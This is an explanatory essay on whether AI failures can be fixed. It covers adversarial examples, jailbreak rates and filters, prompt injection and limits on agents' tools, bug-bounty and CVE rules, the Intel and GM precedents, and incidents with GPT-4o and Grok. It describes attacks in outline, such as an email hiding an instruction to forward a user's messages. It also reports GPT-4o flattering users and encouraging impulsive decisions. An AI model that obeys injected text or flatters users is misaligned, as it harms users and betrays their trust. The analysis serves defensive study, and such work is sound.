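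## Adversarial examples and jailbreaks: what repeated attempts at repair have shown

A developer that halves a chatbot's hallucination rate can expect its customers to see about half as many false statements. A repair is harder to evaluate when the system is under attack, because attackers look for whatever the repair missed. The longest record of such repairs comes from image classifiers, which researchers have tried to protect from adversarial examples since 2013. They have not eliminated the failure, as one might expect them to have done by now if it were an ordinary bug.

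### The discovery and the first repairs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely noticeable change to a photograph could make a classifier label it differently. In one set of examples, a leading classifier of the time labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

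Two findings counted against the explanation that each network had its own random gaps, left by accidents of its training. First, many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate images. Second, networks coped much better with random noise than with deliberate alterations. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. It got none of the digits that they had altered to fool it, although these looked almost normal.

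The same paper suggested a repair, now called adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with their correct labels to the training data. In a preliminary test, a classifier trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary digits, compared with about 1.3% for another common technique. At that stage it looked as if a classifier could become more robust and more accurate at once.

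Other researchers proposed different defences, and most were later broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on the same effect, which hid harmful alterations from the standard tests without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked images. The other two defences used adversarial training, and with the better one the classifier still got 47% of attacked images right.

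The inventors of the broken defences had offered them as general fixes, but the defences were closer to patches, because they stopped mainly the attacks the inventors had tried. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs to find only one that does.

A mathematical proof can show that no alteration to an image up to a given size will change a classifier's answer. But classifiers with such proofs have been less accurate. One on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, has a proof that covers about 32% of its test images, but it gets only 45% of unaltered images right. The network's small size probably explains part of the low score.

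### Training a classifier on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any pattern in an image that helps to predict its label. Some features, such as a tail or ears, survive small alterations. Others predict the label in ordinary photographs but are so faint that a small alteration can reverse them. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier learns to use both kinds. An adversarial example reverses the faint features and leaves the tail and ears intact.

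They tested this as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks.
2. They gave every training photograph a new label. In one version they picked it at random. In another they followed a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog might become a cat.
3. They altered each photograph slightly, so that the classifier gave it the new label. A person would still see a dog.
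4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs and the new labels. To a person, almost all of these labels would look wrong.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The new classifiers reached these accuracies on ordinary photographs:

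| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule version is the most striking, because everything a person could see in the training photographs pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned to call dog-shaped things cats would have got every ordinary dog wrong. This one got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)*, a philosophical discussion of the result, concludes that such patterns cannot be dismissed as quirks of one training set. They would also explain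 why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both have probably learned them.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used, then trained a new classifier on them in the ordinary way. The new classifier was accurate and fairly robust. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

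The experiment does not establish that adversarial examples are an inherent limit, although the paper's title could suggest it. It does suggest that a maker who stops a classifier from using faint patterns may lose some accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how well the remaining features distinguish the classes, and the paper describes an artificial case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it. The paper's explanation also does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had constructed some that do not use any helpful pattern and so look more like bugs in the usual sense.

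### An argument from geometry

Some theorists have argued that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, whatever features it used. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) bases one version of this argument on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the photograph is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. If one label's region fills no more than half of the cube, the other regions together fill at least half. In a cube with this many dimensions, any set that fills at least half of the volume is close to almost every point. A small alteration is therefore enough to change the label of almost every point in the first region.

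Suppose someone picks a random image from that class. The classifier either gets it wrong already or would get it wrong after an alteration of length ε or less, with a probability of at least

1 − *U* · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its own lemma gives π.) *U* measures how tightly clustered the class's images are. If they are spread evenly over the cube, *U* is 1, and an alteration of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of them. The cube's diagonal is about 55 units long.

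The argument applies to any architecture and any training method, but it depends heavily on *U*. Real photographs are not spread evenly over the cube, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, while most points in the cube look like television static. At ε = 1 the formula gives no guarantee once *U* exceeds about 145. If the photographs in a class used only half of the range of each number, *U* would be at least 2^3072, and the guarantee would begin at alterations of about 26 units, which is nearly half of the cube's diagonal and clearly perceptible.

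Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures an alteration. They also consider a classifier that can say "I don't know". It could avoid false labels, much as a chatbot can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but an attacker could still make it useless by altering ordinary images so that it answers "I don't know".

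In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested how far the argument applies to real photographs. They looked for a set of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier could get wrong without putting many other images within an attacker's reach. They found one containing about 6% of the images. Only 18% of all images were either in that set or could be moved into it by changing each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 3% of its range). In principle, a classifier that erred only on that set would have an error rate of 18% under attack, while the best classifier at the time had 53%. That classifier also made more mistakes on ordinary images, but allowing for this raised the estimate only to 29%. Concentration therefore could not explain most of the remaining gap. On handwritten digits, the estimate was 8% and the best classifier had 11%, so concentration may have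 been the main obstacle there.

Their estimate shows that a suitable set of errors exists, but not that any training method could produce a classifier that makes exactly those errors.

### Thirteen years of repairs

RobustBench uses the same limit of 8/255 and tests each classifier with a standard set of four automated attacks. A classifier that nobody has defended gets 94.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right and 0.0% under attack. The best defended classifiers have improved as follows:

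| Year of publication | Best accuracy under attack | Same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked their classifier first in June 2026. An attacker can make this classifier fail on about one in five of the images it would normally get right. The true figure may be higher, because researchers can test only the attacks they have thought of. The second-place classifier originally scored 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.1%.

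This is real progress on a whole class of failures. Accuracy on unaltered images rose along with robustness, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. How much accuracy a defence still loses depends on which undefended classifier it is compared with. The record holder is about one point behind the undefended classifier on the leaderboard, but nearly six points behind the best undefended classifier overall, which scores 99.5%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on robustness rarely mention such comparisons. He examined 186 defended classifiers on four tests. For 90 of them, he had the accuracy of an undefended classifier with the same architecture, and the average loss among these ranged from 4 to 14 points, depending on the test. He suggests that a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection, but that a loss of ten could make a product unusable.

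Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that, with larger models and more data, the robustness of present methods would level off at about 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10^30 computing operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. They then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their classifier, and estimated that human accuracy on the full test would also be around 90%. In roughly one image in ten, the alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted.

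Even a perfect classifier would score only about 90% on this test, because about a tenth of the answer key is wrong. The gap between 74% and 90% is a failure of the classifiers. A badly designed test like this one can make a failure look more inherent than it is.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a newer explanation for that gap. Photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Most of these images look like noise to a person, and they fill so much of the space that any other image is close to one of them. Among the 18 networks compared, those whose images for each class varied in fewer ways were more robust, though even the best were far from matching human perception. This is a correlation,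 so it doesn't prove that the extra variation causes the vulnerability. If it does, adversarial examples result from how current networks learn, and human vision suggests that a better way of learning is possible.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Jailbreaks are harder to measure than adversarial images because a chatbot's user can type anything. RobustBench lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 3%, but chatbots have no similar natural limit on which to base a score or proof of robustness. Testers instead measure how often attacks succeed, or how long an expert needs to find one that works.

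Some companies put filters around their models. Anthropic's are separate AI models that screen conversations for material forbidden by written rules, such as help with making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)* scored an answer by how many of the important topics in a reference answer it covered, so vague or useless replies did not count as successful jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that 86% of its automated jailbreak attempts worked without the filters and 4.4% with them. With the filters, the model also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

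Anthropic described a newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)*, after outside testers, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had attacked various versions of the system. The paper reported that the new filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing power. In this case, at least, Anthropic greatly reduced the failure with little loss of usefulness.

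The UK government's AI Security Institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of these tests and shows that the jailbreaks are becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40. In a talk that month, Xander Davies, who works at the institute, said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*).

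Davies also found that protection varies with the effort a company puts into it. In one comparison, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, and one for other harmful content took ten minutes. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Because resistance comes from engineering work and not automatically from better models, a company has less reason to wait for it to improve. A company whose safeguards fail within ten minutes also can't easily call the failure a "limit" of the technology, rather than a "bug", when another company's safeguards last for seven hours.

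Seven hours is still not long for a determined attacker. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the safeguards on models that companies run on their own computers "modestly effective" and describes an arms race between attack and defence. He thinks it is impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models. Some companies rely on these safeguards when making release decisions, so it matters whether the safeguards make misuse impossible or only much harder.

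### One miss in 10,000

Suppose a filter misses one harmful attempt in 10,000. If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If each attempt independently has a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and about a 95% chance in 30,000. At the 4.4% rate Anthropic reported for its first filters, an attacker would have a better than even chance after 16 attempts.

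The same formula applies to accidents. If 10,000 people each ask a chatbot one innocent question, and it gives a dangerous answer one time in 10,000, there is also a 63% chance that at least one of them gets such an answer. But that person didn't seek the dangerous answer and may well ignore it, whereas an attacker chooses what to ask for, recognises a success, and can reuse or publish it. The average rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm from accidents, but the chance of at least one success matters more for attacks.

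The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that each has the same 1-in-10,000 chance whatever happened before, but real attempts rarely are. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending that text 10,000 times is no better than sending it once. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may have a better chance. This is a good reason to measure expert hours, as the AI Security Institute does, instead of relying only on a success rate.

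Detection also lowers the attacker's chances, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts produces thousands of blocked requests. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, each account gives the attacker only a 0.1% chance of success. Reaching 63% again would take 1,000 accounts, and if each one needs a new payment card or phone number, many attackers will give up. A filter that would be inadequate alone may therefore work well alongside monitoring and bans. Monitoring also lets the company patch jailbreaks it sees in use.

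None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run the model privately. Davies reports that such open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Account bans also do little against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account and can simply send an email to someone who has one.

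### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the database fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A website might build a command by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a form, and if the visitor typed something that looked like part of a command, the database could carry it out.

Programmers have a general fix for SQL injection, called a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, such as a name to look up. The fix covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and the website loses nothing by using it. SQL injection is a clear example of a fixable bug because it still happens mostly when a programmer fails to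 use the fix.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence, and uses all of it to predict the next word. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. But training only gives the model a tendency to ignore them, not a rule like the database's, so a new wording may defeat it. Adding a rule would also be difficult, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If a user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the assistant should follow the instructions in the email.

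The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Its blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, advised them to reduce its likelihood and impact. Later that month, OpenAI wrote about the security of its Atlas browser, in which an AI agent can act for the user, and said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. By contrast, OpenAI had said three months earlier that hallucinations were not inevitable.

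Both statements are judgements about systems built on present language models, not proofs, and a future architecture might keep instructions and data apart. Rescorla is a little more cautious and says only that nobody currently knows how to secure AI agents completely, but the difference is small for a company deciding what to sell this year.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. This is possible because a model acts only through the software around it. To send an email, for example, an AI assistant produces a request to use a "tool", and ordinary software carries out the request. That software can follow fixed rules, such as refusing to send anything to an address the user has never written to, or asking the user to approve each message.

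The email's hidden instruction to forward the recipient's last ten messages works only if the assistant reads the attacker's email, has access to the other messages, and can send data out. An assistant without a tool for sending email can't carry out the instruction even if it tries to, provided it has no other way to get data out, such as opening web pages. This restriction doesn't rely on a filter to recognise the attack, so it works however many times the attacker tries and however the instruction is worded. It comes close to a general fix for this particular theft, even though the model is as easy to deceive as before.

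The restriction makes the assistant less useful, since people buy one partly so that it will send emails. If they have to approve every message, they may start approving them without reading. The restriction also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A manipulated assistant that can only write summaries can still write a false one, and its user might act on it.

Designers therefore have to choose which abilities to remove for each use. They could stop an assistant that sorts newsletters from sending email without causing much inconvenience. An assistant that pays invoices has to read documents from strangers and move money, so its designers can limit the amounts and recipients but can't eliminate the danger. The NCSC suggested that a language model may be the wrong technology where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

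## Who decides whether a failure counts as a bug

A person who catches a chatbot inventing a court case, or gets an AI assistant to obey a hidden instruction, will usually report it to the company that made the system. That company's staff are the first to decide whether the failure is a bug. They work from written rules, most of which leave out hallucinations and jailbreaks.

### What developers pay for

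Large AI developers run bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting faults. Under the rules Anthropic published in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, finders must send steps to reproduce the fault, and they earn nothing if staff cannot reproduce it. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a fault, and pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

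Staff may also conclude that the product is working as intended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic does not count this as a vulnerability and holds the user who turned the mode on responsible. A report can earn $100 if it leads Anthropic to document a risk without changing the product.

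The lawyer's invented precedent would not reach this stage. Anthropic limits the programme to infrastructure and code, and asks people to email hallucinations and jailbreaks to a separate address. Google (2023) likewise excluded false answers and jailbreaks in a user's own session, and referred people to a channel for reporting content, but it accepted prompt injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing. In October 2025 Google opened a new AI programme that excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wanted reports of them, but did not think a reward programme was the right way to handle them. An injection could still qualify because of its effects, for example if it made Google Home unlock a door.

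OpenAI gave a fuller reason when it launched its first bug bounty programme in 2023. Its rules, which TechTarget quoted, described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI added that they often needed substantial research, so it was saying that they needed a general fix, not that they were inherent limits. A bounty programme pays for faults that someone can patch. Another reason to exclude hallucinations is the number of reports they could generate. One OpenAI model got 26% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, so anyone who asked it 1,000 of them could have filed about 260 reports.

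In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public programme for reporting safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, if they work at least 50% of the time. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so these flaws must be fixable to qualify. The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A hidden instruction that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 people with such an agent could expect to hijack 100 of the agents.

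Microsoft rates a prompt injection by the damage it does. An injection that steals another user's data is "Critical" if it requires no action by the victim and "Important" if it requires a click. Microsoft rates adversarial examples the same way. It gives harmful or false content no severity rating and classifies it only as in or out of scope. Its category for false content covers material created to deceive, which would not obviously include an unintentionally false citation.

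| Developer | Hallucinations | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Out of scope; content channel | Out of scope; content channel | Out of scope by that name since 2025, though some effects qualify |
| OpenAI | Not among the listed risks | Out of scope, apart from private programmes | In scope if it works at least half the time and does harm |
| Microsoft | In scope only as deceptive content | Depends on the content; no severity rating | In scope; rating depends on the damage |
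| Anthropic | Out of scope; separate address | Out of scope; separate address | Not mentioned by name |

The same weakness in a model can therefore be a critical vulnerability or no vulnerability, depending on what the surrounding software lets the model do. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but it means a company's refusal to call something a bug is weak evidence that nobody could fix it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* come close to classifying some problems as unfixable by contrasting vulnerabilities, which need a fix, with abuse risks that are "often inherent to product features".

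### Jailbreaks that do earn money

Companies pay for jailbreaks when they consider the harm serious enough. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack an unreleased safety system. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), the company accepted only repeatable jailbreaks that worked across a range of harms. In 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. These programmes avoid endless reports by setting a fixed challenge and paying for a method that defeats it.

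Anthropic has also drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

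Staff may raise a jailbreak's score if it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. A failure that is hard to fix therefore counts as more serious on this scale, though ordinary bounty programmes may not count it at all.

### The catalogue of software vulnerabilities

A software company that confirms a vulnerability can assign it a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list that security teams use to track what they need to repair. To qualify, a weakness must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data. A legal precedent invented by an AI system does not fit easily, because the error leaks no information, lets nobody tamper with the system and does not stop it from running.

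OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but it does not assign them to hallucinations, jailbreaks or policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally assigns them only to faults in software it distributes, not to faults on its own servers, so even an ordinary security hole in ChatGPT's servers might never appear in the CVE catalogue.

The chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, defends excluding models from the CVE system in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the fault is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and repair it. For adversarial examples, jailbreaks and leaked training data, NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. It regards these as properties of machine-learning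 systems in general, and would assign any CVE number to the application that failed to control access or screen the input. It makes a possible exception for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because that fault belongs to one identifiable set of weights.

One example is CVE-2024-3303, a record listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, for GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion from GitLab. The record lists the affected versions, up to but not including 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so customers know which update to install. The update closed that route to the data, and customers do not need to know whether the model became any more resistant to prompt injection.

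NVIDIA's argument works well for such cases, but it leaves the most widespread failures without an entry because every model has them. People in the CVE programme have not found the boundary obvious either. In January 2025 its AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that a survey on which cases deserved a CVE number had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arose in applications, not in models.

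### Reporting flaws that are not vulnerabilities

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues at more than a dozen institutions proposed a separate system for reporting AI flaws in 2025. These flaws include hallucinations and racial bias in medical imaging, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). A flaw can exist without an attacker or a security breach, and people may discover it only after millions have used the product.

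The proposal has three parts. Outsiders would report flaws on a standard form, with enough information for the developer to reproduce and rank them. Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. A public Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every developer whose models might have the same flaw, and track what each did about it. Ruth Appel, a co-author at Stanford, explains that flaws often occur in several models with similar training data or designs. Longpre's group therefore wants reports of such flaws shared, whereas NVIDIA treats a flaw's presence in many models as a reason not to catalogue it. These positions are compatible, because customers use CVE numbers to identify what to update, and developers would use shared reports to decide what to investigate.

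One objection is that developers would receive more reports than they could use. The CVE Program already has this problem with ordinary software. At its July forum (CVE Program, 2026), people who handle vulnerability reports described duplicates, false alarms and vague submissions, many of them written with AI, and said the workload was hard to sustain. One speaker, Jerry Gamblin, warned against panic because only a small share of catalogued vulnerabilities need urgent action. Ordinary software bugs are at least fairly easy to confirm, because the program usually fails in the same way each time.

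A model may not repeat a failure every time it is given the same question. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 5% of the time, an employee who tries the question ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The employee would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A report that "the chatbot gave bad medical advice" is close to useless, but a developer can test one that gives the exact question and says the answer was wrong in 7 of 40 attempts. A standard form could require these details, which would answer much of the complaint about vagueness. The number of reports is harder to deal with, since nobody can tell in advance which of a thousand different false answers share a cause.

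### Intel and "operating as designed"

Computer chips provide a precedent for a maker declining to call a failure a bug when the failure affects a whole class of products. On January 3, 2018, after news that researchers had found ways to steal data from Intel's processors, Intel said that reports of a "bug" or "flaw" unique to its products were incorrect, and that the attacks worked on devices "operating as designed".

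The attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, exploit speculative execution. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can detect these traces by timing how quickly the processor retrieves data, and use them to infer secrets such as passwords. Designers intended processors to work this way, so Intel's statement was defensible if a "bug" means a departure from the design. But they did not intend to let one program read another's secrets, and the CVE catalogue listed the attacks under three numbers. Spectre also affected chips from AMD and Arm, so a failure can evidently get a CVE number even if nearly every product of its kind has it.

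Intel and other companies repaired what they could. Operating-system updates blocked Meltdown by keeping the system's memory separate from that of ordinary programs. Intel also issued new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, against one form of Spectre, but on January 22 it told customers to stop installing it because some computers were restarting unexpectedly. Intel measured a slowdown of 6% or less on its newest desktop and laptop chips. Older chips and some storage-heavy server tasks slowed more. In March, Intel announced hardware changes against Meltdown and one form of Spectre, and left the other form to software fixes. Researchers later found related attacks, including Foreshadow (2018), ZombieLoad (2019) and Downfall (2023). A chip without speculative execution would be immune to all of them, but few people would buy one because it would be so slow.

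By mid-February 2018 customers had filed 30 class actions, many alleging that Intel had sold defective chips and concealed the problem. A federal judge in Oregon dismissed the combined American consumer case in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. Intel did not have to pay those customers, but it still had to make repairs for years despite its choice of words.

### General Motors and "customer convenience"

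General Motors (GM) delayed a repair that its engineers already knew how to make because it had misclassified the failure. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee brushed the key, the switch could move out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. A Cobalt stalled this way on GM's test track in 2004, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

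GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. Valukas told the US Senate (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014) that engineers in 2004 and 2005 knew about the stalls but did not realise the airbags would fail too. They treated the fault as a matter of customer convenience, so committees debated whether each possible fix was worth its cost. If they had classed it as a safety defect, cost would not have dominated the discussion.

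The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputes that this was an innocent misunderstanding. Stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls in the industry, and GM had lost a court case about it, so engineers did not need to know about the airbags to see that a stall was dangerous. The Center also points out that a supplier had designed a safer version of the switch in 2001.

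GM's language became milder as the problem went on. A notice to dealers in February 2005 mentioned stalling (Valukas, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014). A draft of the bulletin that followed in December also used the word "stall", but GM removed it before sending the bulletin to dealers and the regulator (CNNMoney, *GM deleted references to engines stalling*, 2014). In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect" (ABA Journal, *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*). The presentation came three years after engineers had misclassified the switch, so it cannot explain the original mistake, but it may well have made the mistake harder to correct.

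In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Investigators spent years wondering why cars from 2008 onwards had far fewer airbag failures when the switch appeared unchanged. Valukas found that people outside GM had linked the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed airbag data in 2007 and 2010, but the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA had too little evidence to open a formal investigation. In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned the company that it might face punitive damages. GM staff understood the change only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them.

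Even then GM took ten more months to report the defect. Its executives met on December 17, 2013, did not agree to report it, and did not meet again until January 31, according to NHTSA's acting head (Friedman, 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*). GM notified the regulator on February 7, 2014, about ten years after the stall on the test track. GM later acknowledged that the switch had caused at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

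NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which GM signed that May, puts the recall at 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. GM admitted reporting the defect late and paid $35 million, the maximum for the delay and about $16 per vehicle. The order requires GM to disavow in its training the advice on wording. It also bars GM from delaying a recall decision on the grounds that it has not yet found a defect's exact cause or a remedy. GM must therefore decide whether a fault is dangerous before it knows whether the fault is fixable. OpenAI does the reverse under its bounty rules, considering unlisted flaws only if they have discrete remediation steps.

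### GPT-4o's flattery

AI companies sometimes trace a failure to one change and reverse it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that it had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

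OpenAI published a fuller explanation on May 2. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had said the model felt slightly "off", but the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and afterwards promised to treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block its release.

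This explains why the flattery suddenly got worse, and restoring the old model reversed that. But flattery predated the update. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found it in five AI assistants from several companies, and found that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. It also continued after the withdrawal. When OpenAI tested models in August 2025 on prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o gave flattering replies to 14.5% of them and the new GPT-5 to fewer than 6%. Withdrawing the update fixed the sudden increase, but reducing the underlying tendency took a new model, which still did not eliminate it.

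### Grok's "unauthorized modification"

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message. It promised to publish the prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

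The explanation is plausible, because a single sentence in a system prompt can change every answer. But it attributes the failure to a person and does not explain why xAI's systems let one employee make such a change. xAI had already had a warning in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had added it without approval.

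In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a change to code outside the language model. It said the change had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours and led it to echo users' extremist posts. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) recounts that around the start of 2026 Grok produced millions of sexualised edits of photographs of people, including minors, at the request of X users. The article takes these incidents as evidence that nobody can reliably control current AI, and compares companies' repairs to patching holes in a dam that is about to burst.

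The incidents do not support quite so general a conclusion. By xAI's account, the first two failures came from instructions that its staff or software had given the model, and better review of changes could have prevented both. With the photographs, Grok was doing what users asked, but xAI could have withdrawn the editing feature until its safeguards worked, without solving the general problem of controlling AI. If xAI's explanations are right, it fixed a different fault each time. Those explanations give little reassurance about the next fault, because each dealt with the change that had just gone wrong and none covered why xAI kept discovering such faults only after the public had seen them.

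## When US courts treat an AI failure as a defect

A company's label for a failure does not bind a court. Someone injured by a product can sue its maker, and a judge or jury decides whether the product was defective, using rules that courts developed for products such as bottles, cars and drugs. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises these rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

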